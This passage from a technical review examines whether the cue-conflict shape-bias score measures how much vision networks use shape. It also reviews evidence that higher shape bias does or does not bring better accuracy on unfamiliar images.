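An encoder can have high spatial structure without being shape-biased. For example, it could give all patches of fur similar features and all patches of grass a different set of similar features. Its spatial structure would be high because nearby patches usually show the same material, but it would have used only texture. The measure doesn't involve classes or conflicts between cues, and Singh and colleagues did not test shape bias. Their results show that an encoder's accuracy can be a poor guide to its value as a training target, but they don't show that shape-biased encoders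 make better targets.

Predictability is also a problem for representation alignment, because the encoder receives the clean image while the diffusion model receives a noisy one. *MaskAlign* (2026) points out that heavy noise leaves the model only coarse structure to use, while the target always includes fine detail. Its method therefore relies less on matching every patch. *No Other Representation Component Is Needed* (2025) removes the outside encoder. An early layer of the diffusion model learns to match a later layer of a teacher copy, which receives a less noisy version of the same image. This narrows the gap between the two models' inputs.

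### Targets fitted to human judgements

Training targets can also come from people. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) used people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the study's publication in *Nature*.

There are far too few such judgements to train a large network, so the researchers first fitted a teacher model to them. They learned a linear transformation of the features of SigLIP, a large encoder, that made its choices resemble people's. The teacher then picked the same odd one out as people in 61.7% of cases, close to the maximum of 66.7% set by people's disagreement with one another. Next, the researchers grouped ImageNet photographs by the teacher's features and assembled new sets of three, with two photographs from one group and one from another.

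For each set of three images, the student learns to match the teacher's pairwise similarities, converted into probabilities by softmax. It therefore only has to reproduce which images are alike and by how much, not the teacher's features. A penalty on changes to the student's weights helps preserve what it learned in earlier training.

This improved accuracy on unfamiliar images. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, every student improved, by up to 9.5 points. Every student also improved on the four BREEDS benchmarks, in which each class's training and test images come from different subgroups. When linear classifiers had only one labelled example per class, the new features did better in 32 of 40 comparisons.

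Some of this may come from relying less on texture. In one of the original transformers, the features of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background. After training, they were closer to those of other animals. But a lizard isn't shaped like a bird or a fish, and people group the three together because they know they are all animals. The training could therefore weaken a network's reliance on texture by teaching it about categories and nothing about outlines. Muttenthaler and colleagues' main results don't include a shape bias score that could separate the two explanations.

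## Whether the cue-conflict score measures the use of shape

Almost every shape bias reported for a network comes from the same 1,200 cue-conflict images. Critics argue that these images give texture an unfair advantage. They also argue that a network that picks texture when the cues conflict may not need it in an ordinary photograph, and that a network can score higher without getting better at recognising shape.

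### Texture in the background

Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, while the shape takes up only part of it. In the picture of a cat with elephant skin, for example, the background is elephant skin too. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) tested how much this matters. They gave the same standard ResNet-50 the usual cue-conflict images, then versions with a different background or a smaller object.

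The last two columns of the table follow from the shape bias and the share of images on which the answer matched either cue.

| Change to the images | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 14% | 52% |
| Landscape in the background | 55.2% | 32% | 26% |
| White background | 66.3% | 44% | 22% |
| White background, object at half size | 87.7% | 50% | 7% |
| White background, object at quarter size | 89.1% | 38% | 5% |

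With a white background, the same network favours shape. It gives the shape's label three times as often as before, so the background texture must have been overriding many shapes that the network could recognise. As Wolff and Wolff faded the original background back in, the preference for texture rose roughly linearly.

Object size affects the score because an object half as wide has half the outline but only a quarter of the surface, and so less texture relative to its outline. At quarter size, though, the score rises even as shape answers fall. This happens because the score is the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers, and texture answers fall by a larger proportion.

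Wolff and Wolff also trained small networks on artificial images, each containing two of ten simple features (three shapes, three textures and four colours). They then combined features from different classes and recorded which class the network chose. The networks tended to follow whichever feature covered more pixels, whatever its type. Swapping the features' sizes reversed the preference. A feature also lost influence if it varied more, resembled a feature of another class or was missing from some training images. Wolff and Wolff conclude that convolutional networks have no built-in preference for texture. Ten artificial features are a narrow basis for that conclusion, but the experiment shows that the choice of test images can produce a preference for either shape or texture.

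However, a white background both removes texture and makes the silhouette stand out sharply, so 66% isn't a truer measure of the network's shape bias than 21%. A score of 50% has no special meaning on either set of images. Comparisons between observers on the same images are safer, and people chose the shape on the original images despite the background.

Geirhos and colleagues' cut-outs are further counter-evidence. Their backgrounds had no texture, and the networks still favoured texture, though less strongly. Wolff and Wolff reply that filling a silhouette with a new texture erases the object's internal contours, which style transfer partly preserves.

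### Outlines in the texture, and icons on the screen

A texture can also contain shapes. The "clock" texture, for example, comes from pictures of clocks, and parts of their outlines can survive style transfer. Kim and colleagues checked this by comparing networks' accuracy, class by class, on different kinds of images. Accuracy on the texture cue was correlated with accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings, though the two would be largely unrelated if style transfer separated the cues cleanly. Accuracy on the shape cue was correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but mostly not with accuracy on silhouettes. Some "texture" answers may therefore depend on pieces of outline, and "shape" answers may be weak evidence that a network uses overall form.

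The human score may overstate how much people rely on shape, because they answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the 16 categories, which could have encouraged them to go by shape. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) and *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) both raise this objection. Neither group repeated the original experiment without the icons, so the size of any effect is unknown.

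People may also choose the shape because they can't make out the texture. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues in cue-conflict images, the participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. This would help explain why people in the original experiment still mostly chose the shape when told to ignore it. It doesn't explain why the networks recognised the degraded shapes in the same pictures much less often than people did.

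### A test closer to the one used with children

In the original developmental studies, the texture stayed within the object, the objects were unfamiliar, and the child compared objects instead of naming them from a list. Tartaglini and colleagues changed the test for networks step by step to match these conditions. As Ritter and colleagues had done for shape and colour, they tested whether a network's features for an anchor image were closer to those of an image with the same shape or one with the same texture. Every trial produces a decision, so none is discarded.

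In their first experiment, Tartaglini and colleagues took the standard cue-conflict images and faded the background to white in six steps. With the full background, an ordinary ResNet-50 chose the shape match in only 2% of trials, far below its usual score of about 20%. With a white background, it slightly preferred shape. A vision transformer, CLIP and a network trained on video from a camera worn by a young child reached 70% to 80%, and a ResNet-50 trained without labels, using a method called DINO, came close to 100%. The networks trained with labels showed much the same pattern when scored by the original classification procedure, so the change of background matters more than the change of task.

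An untrained ResNet-50 also strongly preferred shape. The shape match had exactly the same outline as the anchor, in the same place, so comparing pixels could have produced this preference. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore shrank the objects and moved them to random positions. Some networks then chose shape less often, but every network still chose it more than 50% of the time.

The third experiment is the closest to the test used with children. It combined 16 simple, unfamiliar shapes with 16 photographed textures. All the networks preferred shape when the objects were small and aligned, but some preferred texture when the objects were large. When the objects were in different positions, the untrained ResNet-50 performed at chance, while the ImageNet-trained one chose shape more often. Training on ordinary photographs thus seems to make a network more sensitive to shape,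 even though that network chooses texture on the original cue-conflict images.

### Preference and reliance

Burgert and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a cue-conflict image only shows which cue a network follows when both are present. The network may follow the more conspicuous cue even if it could classify the image without it. To find out what a network relies on, they remove one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measure how accurate the network remains.

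They used 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories and altered them in four ways:

- To disrupt overall shape, they cut the photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
- To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges.
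- To suppress colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

Twenty people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from written category names, which avoids the problem with the icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
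| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy without texture and 72% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet depend mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. Training ResNet-50 for longer with stronger image alterations reduced its dependence on local shape, so this dependence isn't a fixed property of the architecture. CLIP's results were the closest to people's.

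The filter is weaker than the shuffling. Burgert and colleagues found that the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture in a photograph, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A network that depended equally on both cues would therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffling. The cuts between the pieces also reduce accuracy by themselves. When the researchers drew the grid lines of an 8 by 8 shuffle over an intact photograph, the basic ResNet-50 kept only 54% of its accuracy. Shuffling the pieces as well reduced this to 7%, so the lines explain much of the loss but not all.

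The test can detect reliance on texture. When the same filter removed texture, networks trained on satellite images lost much more accuracy than networks trained on everyday photographs, presumably because fields and housing estates look like textures from above. This makes the small loss on everyday photographs better evidence that those networks rely little on texture.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as texture. A 37-pixel piece of a photograph can contain an eye or the rim of a wheel, which isn't texture by Geirhos and colleagues' definition because its statistics vary across the piece. But the basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after the 3 by 3 shuffle destroyed the object's overall form, which agrees with the earlier finding that networks can classify many ImageNet photographs from small parts. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against calling those parts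 texture than against the claim that ordinary networks neglect overall form.

### The same pieces in another arrangement

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests models' use of overall form directly. A visual anagram is a pair of pictures made of the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

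A diffusion model generates both pictures together. At each step of removing noise, it makes one prediction for the current picture as a wolf and another for the rearranged picture as an elephant. The program moves the second prediction's pieces back to their original places and combines the two predictions, so the picture gradually fits both descriptions better.

The test has 72 such pairs and nine animal categories. The result is the configural shape score:

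configural shape score = pairs with both pictures named correctly / all pairs

A network that classifies pictures only by their pieces has the same evidence for both, so it tends to give them the same label, which can be right for at most one of them. Random guessing would get both right for 1 pair in 81, or about 1.2%.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. The best were large vision transformers that had learned from captions or without labels, and some of these performed nearly as well as people. SigLIP, a caption-trained transformer, got 78% of the pairs right. A transformer of the same size trained on labels got 24%, although the two were about equally accurate on ImageNet. DINOv2, which learned without labels, got 61%, and an ordinary ResNet-50 got 17%. BagNets, which can't combine distant parts of an image, scored between 1% and 6%, so the seams where pieces meet don't reveal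 the answer.

Restyled training raised the shape bias of several networks substantially but had little or no effect on their configural score. The same was true of adversarial training and of a method that passes on only the strongest responses in each layer. Doshi and colleagues explain that a network can raise its shape bias either by representing shape better or by representing texture worse. Restyled training teaches a network to discount texture, which doesn't help with an anagram, because the two pictures in an anagram differ only in how their pieces are arranged.

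Restyling also leaves pieces of contour intact, so a network can classify many restyled photographs correctly without learning how the parts of an object fit together. Doshi and colleagues found that small patches of the image still had the most influence on the answers of a ResNet-50 trained on restyled images. They also found that masking the background of the cue-conflict images raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as restyled training did on the unmasked images.

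The mechanism behind high configural scores fits this account. In DINOv2's middle layers, preventing each patch from using information from distant patches sharply lowered the score, while blocking information from its nearest neighbours had little effect. In ResNet-50, pictures made of the same pieces had more similar features than pictures of the same animal, even in the last layer. In a high-scoring caption-trained transformer, pictures of the same animal had the more similar features in the later layers.

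A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the failures could come partly from trouble with the painted style. All the pictures are computer-generated paintings of animals, and the best models have learned from far more varied images than ImageNet contains. ResNet-50 got both pictures right in 17% of pairs, the same as a network would if it recognised 41% of the paintings and its errors on the two pictures in a pair were unrelated. With 72 pairs, most of these scores have a standard error of four to five percentage points. A change of a few points after restyled training would be hard to detect, but a gain as large as the gain in shape bias would be detectable.

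### A replacement for the score

Kim and colleagues built the REFINED-BIAS benchmark to measure shape and texture separately, with images that people and networks can recognise. It has ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. A program makes the shape images by isolating the object and drawing its contours in white on black, and the texture images by cutting patches from inside the object and rearranging them. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

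The benchmark also uses all 1,000 ImageNet labels. In the original test, a network whose top label is "rabbit" can still be scored as choosing "cat", because the conversion to 16 categories ignores most other labels. With all labels allowed, the convolutional networks Kim and colleagues tested classified 4% of the cue-conflict images by shape and 21% by texture, on average. With only the 16 categories allowed, they classified 20% by shape and 30% by texture.

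The new measures are

shape sensitivity = average of 1 / (rank of the correct label), over the shape images

texture sensitivity = average of 1 / (rank of the correct label), over the texture images

shape preference = shape sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

The rank gives a model some credit when it places a correct class just below first. The preference is still a ratio, but readers can check it against the shape and texture sensitivities. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

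| Network | Original shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | New shape preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.51 | 46% |
| ResNet-50, restyled and ordinary photographs | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 | 59% |
| ResNet-50, texture distortion (PRIME) | 34% | 0.80 | 0.53 | 60% |
| AlexNet | 26% | 0.36 | 0.56 | 39% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 50% |
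| ResNet-50, heavy general augmentation | 20% | 0.85 | 0.68 | 56% |
| VGG-16 | 11% | 0.55 | 0.67 | 45% |

The adversarially trained network has the highest original score here, but it recognises both shapes and textures worse than the ordinary ResNet-50. Heavy general augmentation improves recognition of both, despite a slightly lower original score. AlexNet scores slightly above ResNet-50 on the original measure but is far worse at recognising shapes. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 recognise shapes about equally well, but VGG-16 is more sensitive to texture and has a lower original score.

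The replacement has weaknesses too. It measures what a network can recognise from each cue alone, because it never puts the two cues in conflict, and its "preference" compares scores on different categories. Its white outlines on black are also unlike any photograph, which is the problem that led Geirhos and colleagues to use style transfer. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing categories that networks recognise fairly well.

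The results depend heavily on which categories are tested. On the distinctive categories that Kim and colleagues chose, four kinds of training significantly raised the shape preference, and adversarial training had no significant effect. On categories without a distinctive shape or texture, none of the four had a significant effect (p = 0.92 for shape-focused training), but adversarial training did (p = 0.006). Kim and colleagues take this as a reason to use distinctive categories, but it also means that their ranking may not hold for objects in general.

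### Which results hold on other tests

Kim and colleagues compared networks trained in five ways on four tests: the original cue-conflict test, their own test, Tartaglini and colleagues' triplet test, and Burgert and colleagues' suppression test. No kind of training moved networks significantly towards shape on all four. Shape-focused training, which included two networks trained on restyled photographs, did so only on Kim and colleagues' own test. It had no significant effect on the triplet test (p = 0.20) and moved networks towards texture on the suppression test (p = 0.025). This group contained only three networks, and one of them had reverted to classifying mostly by texture after fine-tuning, so the non-significant results are weak evidence that shape-focused training has no effect.

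Whether an ordinary network prefers texture depends on the images, since a white background is enough to reverse the preference in ResNet-50. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that ordinary networks use shape less than people do. Compared with people, an ordinary ResNet-50 is less likely to choose the shape in a conflict, loses more accuracy when its input is cut up and shuffled, and solves far fewer anagrams. Modern training considerably narrows the gap on shuffled photographs.

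Training on restyled photographs improves a network's recognition of contour drawings and sketches, neither of which involves style transfer. Results on the anagrams show no sign of a comparable gain in recognizing how parts are arranged, so the 81% cue-conflict score of the network trained only on restyled photographs is a poor measure of how much it has learned about shape.

The evidence that adversarial training increases the use of shape depends much more on the original cue-conflict score. The large gains on that score disappear on both the anagrams and Kim and colleagues' benchmark. On other images, shuffling harms the performance of adversarially trained networks more, and they do better on photographs reduced to black and white, which suggests that they make some use of coarse shape.

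Large transformers trained on captions show the most consistent evidence of using shape, although they were not trained to have a shape bias. CLIP favored shape in most cue conflicts and in most of Tartaglini and colleagues' white-background trials, and it nearly matched people when Burgert and colleagues disrupted local shape. Related models scored highest on the anagrams, and OpenCLIP favored shape on Kim and colleagues' benchmark. The one exception was Kim and colleagues' linear-probe test on the original images, where OpenCLIP showed no clear preference.

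Tests on other images support two of the methods for inducing a shape bias. The developmental diet helped networks find shapes hidden in scenes, and the student of the event-camera teacher improved on silhouettes and edge maps. Training with heavy noise has much less support. None of these five studies tested a noise-trained classifier or an image generator, so the scores of 57% for Jaini and colleagues' ResNet-50 and 99% for Imagen rest on the original cue-conflict images. The noise-trained network became worse at recognising sketches, so it might well do poorly on a test with outlines.

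## Whether a higher shape bias brings better accuracy on unfamiliar images

A higher shape bias sometimes accompanies better accuracy on unfamiliar images, but in many comparisons the two move in opposite directions. Researchers expected a link because sketches, silhouettes and photographs taken in fog lack much of an object's usual texture but keep much of its form, so a classifier that relies on shape should recognise them better. Geirhos and colleagues argued this in 2018 and concluded that adding restyled photographs to the training set improves robustness "in a very general way". Some researchers still treat the link as established. *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning*, for example, gives it as the reason for testing a shape-biased network on unfamiliar images, and that network did improve in both shape bias and accuracy.

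### Scores on the same 17 datasets

The table lists shape bias alongside OOD accuracy on the 17 model-vs-human datasets. Most figures come from Jaini and colleagues. The shape bias of the adversarially trained networks comes from *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, which almost certainly tested the same copies of these networks. The figures for people and OpenCLIP come from *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026).

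| Observer | Shape bias | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.706 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 0.689 |
| Parti | 92% | 0.58 |
| ViT-22B, 224 pixels | no exact figure | 0.837 |
| ViT-22B, 384 pixels | 87% | 0.798 |
| ViT-L, trained on 14 million images | 42% | 0.733 |
| CLIP, 80 descriptions per label | 57% | 0.708 |
| CLIP, one description per label | 80% | 0.550 |
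| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 60% | 0.78 |
| The same, test images shrunk to 64 pixels and enlarged again | 91% | 0.75 |
| The same, test images blurred | 96% | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 21% | 0.559 |
| ResNet-50, heavy noise in training only | 57% | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training code with limit 0 | 21% | 0.545 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training, limit 0.5 | 41% | 0.551 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training, limit 1 | 48% | 0.547 |
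| ResNet-50, adversarial training, limit 3 | 65% | 0.530 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training, limit 5 | 69% | 0.501 |

Parti's shape bias is 71 points higher than the ordinary ResNet-50's, but its OOD accuracy is only about two points higher. ViT-L usually classifies by texture, yet it has higher OOD accuracy than all three image generators. But these models differ in size, data and training objective, so comparisons between versions of the same model are more informative.

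When Jaini and colleagues used one description per label instead of 80, CLIP's shape bias rose by 23 points and its out-of-distribution accuracy fell by 16 points. The paper is inconsistent about which version of CLIP this was, but its tables use the same name for both rows, so the comparison should hold either way. Shape bias may have risen only because CLIP lost more texture answers than shape answers with the single description.

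The three fine-tuned copies of ViT-22B all started from the same pretrained network, but their OOD accuracy was 0.837 at 224 pixels, 0.798 at 384 and 0.639 at 560. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* presents the 384-pixel copy's shape bias as the record, so the most accurate copy is presumably not the most shape-biased. Fine-tuning and resolution can therefore change OOD accuracy by 20 points among networks that all have a strong shape bias.

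Adversarial training gives the most orderly series of results. As the limit on pixel changes rose from 0 to 5, ResNet-50's shape bias more than tripled, while its OOD accuracy first rose by 0.6 points and then fell to 4.4 points below its starting value. The early gain may not reflect a general improvement on unfamiliar images, since a gain of about ten points on the cue-conflict images alone would account for it.

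### Raising the score without retraining

Wolff and colleagues changed a network's shape bias without changing its weights. They blurred every test image given to OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large transformer trained on captioned images, with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels. Its shape bias rose from 60% to 96%, the human average, while its accuracy on out-of-distribution images fell from 0.78 to 0.72. Shape bias kept rising as they increased the blur. The effect appeared in almost all the models they tested, and an ordinary ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 80% with a blur of 3 pixels.

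The network learned nothing between the two tests, so better shape recognition can't explain the extra 36 points. Blur removes texture from the cue-conflict images and also removes detail that helps the network classify other images. The experiment is strong evidence that the score can rise while accuracy falls, but much weaker evidence about training that teaches a network to recognise shapes, because such training doesn't have to discard detail.

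The same blur raised error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37, above Imagen's 0.31. Wolff and colleagues therefore argue that Imagen resembles people because it receives images only 64 pixels wide, and that its generative training is not needed to explain the resemblance. This explanation is plausible for Imagen but less so for Stable Diffusion and Parti, which received larger images.

They also calculated the highest possible error consistency between a model and people at each level of accuracy. People make mistakes on the 17 datasets, so a model must also make mistakes to err on the same images. The maximum peaks at 0.674, at an OOD accuracy of 0.67, and falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. Once a model is more accurate than people, further gains in accuracy must eventually make its errors less like theirs. A human-like shape bias may be a sensible aim for a model of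 human vision but not the best one for an accurate classifier.

### Forty-eight versions of ResNet-50

Differences in architecture and training data complicate most comparisons between models. Gavrikov and Keuper held both fixed by comparing 48 ResNet-50s that were trained on ImageNet, without outside data, in different ways. Fifteen came from adversarial training code, 12 from augmentation methods, ten from modern training recipes and six from methods that learn features without labels. Three were trained on restyled photographs, one had random filters that stayed frozen, and one was the ordinary baseline. They ran every test themselves because earlier studies had often copied scores from papers that prepared their test images differently.

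They measured three kinds of bias:

- Shape bias, on the standard cue-conflict images.
- Spectral bias, which is the share of its clean accuracy that a network keeps when a filter leaves only low or only high frequencies.
- The critical band, which is the frequency channel that Subramanian and colleagues had measured in people and networks.

They then calculated rank correlations between each bias and accuracy on four kinds of test. For shape bias, the results were:

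| Kind of test | Relation to shape bias |
|---|---|
| Photographs like the training set | Strong negative correlation |
| Corrupted images and naturally difficult photographs | No significant correlation without adversarial training; with it, accuracy rises slightly and then falls |
| Sketches, artistic renditions and restyled photographs | Moderate positive correlation without adversarial training; with it, best at a shape bias of about 50% |
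| Adversarial attacks | No significant correlation without adversarial training; with it, best at a shape bias of about 50% |

Among the adversarially trained networks, for example, accuracy on artistic renditions rose from 35.8% at a shape bias of 21% to 41.0% at 45%, then fell to 33.1% at 69%. Linear and rank correlations would largely miss this rise and fall, so Gavrikov and Keuper also inspected the plots. A smaller set of vision transformers trained only on ImageNet gave similar results.

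Their published scores also let us compare the most shape-biased networks with those trained with modern recipes, which mostly combine longer training with stronger general augmentation. Eight of the 48 networks had a shape bias above 50%. Five of these were trained adversarially. The other three were trained on heavy noise, on restyled photographs only, or with DeepAugment and AugMix. The table gives each group's average accuracies, calculated from the individual scores.

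| | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Ten modern recipes | Three shape-biased networks, other training | Five shape-biased networks, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | 21% | about 20% or less | 51–81% | 54–72% |
| Clean photographs | 76.2% | 79.6% | 67.7% | 61.3% |
| Naturally difficult photographs | 0.0% | 10.5% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted images | 41.1% | 49.8% | 47.9% | 33.0% |
| Sketches | 24.1% | 29.1% | 27.6% | 20.3% |
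| Artistic renditions | 36.2% | 40.6% | 41.2% | 36.6% |
| Restyled photographs | 37.1% | 38.1% | 65.2% | 42.0% |
| Adversarial attack | 18.4% | 31.4% | 33.7% | 58.4% |

The modern training recipes improved accuracy on every kind of image without raising shape bias. Even on sketches, where shape should matter most, networks trained with these recipes did better on average than either group of shape-biased networks. Gains on unfamiliar images therefore don't require a strong shape bias, though a strong texture bias isn't enough to produce them. The network with the lowest shape bias, 13%, got 6.4% of the naturally difficult photographs right, while another with a shape bias of 17% got 16.7%.

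Clean accuracy was a better predictor than shape bias. Its average correlation with the benchmarks, excluding restyled photographs and adversarial attacks, was 0.79. In these networks, higher shape bias went with lower clean accuracy, so choosing the most shape-biased network would often mean choosing one that was less accurate on unfamiliar images too. But training can raise both clean accuracy and shape bias, as the accuracy-favouring version of Lu and colleagues' developmental diet did on ecoset.

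The other biases predicted accuracy no more reliably. Relying more on low frequencies helped mainly against adversarial attacks. Networks with some ability to use high frequencies tended to be more accurate on everything except attacks, although the best network recognised only 9% of the images on average from these frequencies alone. Networks with narrower critical bands tended to be more accurate on clean and corrupted photographs but less accurate under attack.

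Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that none of these biases alone explains how well a network generalises. Their study can't rule out that shape bias helps in combination with other factors, and they note that their adversarially trained networks were very similar to one another. The study also included only one network for most methods, which makes small differences uncertain. *BiasBed* (2022), a testbed for methods that reduce texture bias, found that some of these methods make training unstable and that some have no significant effect under proper statistical tests.

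### Gains and losses within one average

Average accuracy over many kinds of images can rise even when accuracy on most of them falls. Suppose a network gains 20 points on four of the 17 datasets and loses 5 points on each of the other 13. Its OOD accuracy rises by 0.9 points, but someone who needs a classifier for one of those 13 kinds of image would be better off with the original network.

Restyled photographs can have a particularly large effect on average accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper averaged accuracy on sketches, artistic renditions and restyled photographs into a score for recognising "concepts". The ResNet-50 trained only on restyled photographs scores 21 points higher than the ordinary one, but 18 of those points come from the restyled photographs, which resemble its training images. Its accuracy is only 6 points higher on sketches and 4 points higher on artistic renditions.

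A network trained on both restyled and ordinary photographs scored 29.7% on sketches and 41.6% on renditions, about the same as the 30.1% and 40.2% scored by the network trained on restyled photographs alone. It also scored 7 points higher on corrupted images, despite having less than half the shape bias. Networks therefore seem to gain most of the benefit for drawings and paintings well before they reach a strong shape bias.

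Other ways of raising shape bias don't always help with sketches. Heavy noise and adversarial training lowered accuracy on sketches, while learning from the event-camera teacher raised it.

*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) also found mixed effects. Across networks trained with different augmentations, those with a higher shape bias were usually more accurate on images with altered styles and less accurate on a group of noisy images. The paper advises against raising a network's shape bias to make it robust. The trend for noise can't be general, since training on noise raises both shape bias and accuracy on noisy images. The trend probably depends on which augmentations a study includes.

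The networks that do well on blurred images also differ from those that do well on high-pass filtered ones. Imagen, for instance, does well on blurred images and badly on high-pass filtered ones. All three image generators were considerably worse than people at recognising rotated images. They also struggled to draw upside-down objects, which suggests that they had learned what objects look like mainly in their usual orientation. A shape bias doesn't solve this problem, because a rotated outline is unfamiliar too.

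Natural changes in photographs usually leave the texture of objects intact. Among the ResNet-50s, only strongly texture-biased networks improved much on naturally difficult photographs. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that some texture bias may be necessary here, possibly because the misleading cues in these photographs have more to do with shape. The modern training recipes could also have helped for other reasons.

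People have a strong shape bias, but they aren't better than models at recognizing images with every kind of distortion. On *LAION-C*, people and the best models did about equally well when the images were broken into mosaics, disturbed by glitches or covered with vertical lines. The best model was far more accurate than the best person when stickers or geometric shapes covered part of the object, or when a checkerboard pattern changed the brightness.

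### Common causes

Where shape bias and accuracy do rise together, a third factor may be raising both. Suppose more varied training images increase shape bias and, separately, improve accuracy on unfamiliar images. If the relations are linear and nothing else connects the two outcomes, then

correlation of shape bias with accuracy = (correlation of variety with shape bias) × (correlation of variety with accuracy)

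If the correlations on the right were 0.75 and 0.8, shape bias and accuracy would correlate at 0.6 even though neither affects the other. Raising shape bias in some other way would then not improve accuracy.

Varied training images can plausibly increase both shape bias and accuracy on unfamiliar images. If a training set shows dogs in photographs, drawings and poor light, the outline is a more dependable cue than the fur, so the network learns to rely on it more. The network also gets direct practice with drawings and poor light, which helps on similar test images whatever cue it uses. Mummadi and colleagues' experiments with styles and edge maps support this explanation for corrupted images. The researchers attribute the improvement to varied styles and call shape bias a byproduct.

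Hermann and colleagues found that SimCLR's higher shape bias is probably explained by the image alterations used in its training, which include colour distortion and blur. The toolbox's ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR has an out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy of 0.596, compared with 0.559 for the ordinary network. Several of the 17 datasets also change colours or blur the image, so some of this advantage may come from training on similar changes.

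Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training can produce smoother filters, which block pixel noise and also pass on less fine texture. These filters may be a common cause of robustness to noise and higher shape bias, without the network having learned anything new about outlines.

But more data doesn't always raise shape bias along with accuracy. Training on 940 million images brings a ResNet-50's OOD accuracy to 0.677, twelve points above the ordinary network's. Gavrikov and Keuper tested a ResNet-50 trained on 100 million additional images and found that it generally performed better than the baseline, but its shape bias was still 21%. Large datasets may increase accuracy on unfamiliar images by providing a wider range of examples, even when the network still relies mainly on texture. Size may also contribute to the largest models' accuracy. ViT-22B did better than smaller transformers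 on unfamiliar photographs, roughly in line with its better accuracy on ImageNet.

Progress during training can also produce a correlation. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, followed one OpenCLIP transformer from random weights through 65 passes over its training data. Its texture bias and the share of accuracy it lost to Gaussian noise both peaked early and then declined, with a correlation of 0.62. They suggest a shared mechanism, in which the network first learns simple local features and later more abstract ones. But the two measures could also follow similar curves because the network was improving in many ways at once, so the correlation can't show whether using shape made it more robust to noise.

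A better test keeps the training images the same and changes only the cue that determines their labels. Li and colleagues did this with restyled photographs, training one ResNet-50 on shape labels, one on texture labels and one on both. Gavrikov and Keuper later tested all three models.

| Labels on the restyled images | Shape bias | Corrupted images | Sketches | Artistic renditions | Adversarial attack |
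|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restyled images | 21% | 41.1% | 24.1% | 36.2% | 18.4% |
| Texture | 20% | 41.8% | 24.3% | 36.8% | 16.8% |
| Shape | 28% | 47.6% | 27.9% | 40.6% | 25.2% |
| Shape and texture | 26% | 48.3% | 28.4% | 40.8% | 26.0% |

Training on restyled images raised accuracy on corrupted images by 6.5 points when the labels followed the shape, and it also improved accuracy on sketches and renditions and resistance to attack. It made almost no difference when the labels followed the texture, so the variety of the images alone can't explain the gains. This is some of the best evidence that learning to classify by shape can help.

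This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of using outlines. Training with shape labels also teaches a network to give the same answer when an image's style changes, and this tolerance may be what helps with noise and blur. The network trained with both labels also did slightly better on all four tests than the one trained with shape labels alone, despite a slightly lower shape bias. To isolate the effect of outlines, an experiment would have to improve the network's recognition of them without also giving it more practice at ignoring changes in style.
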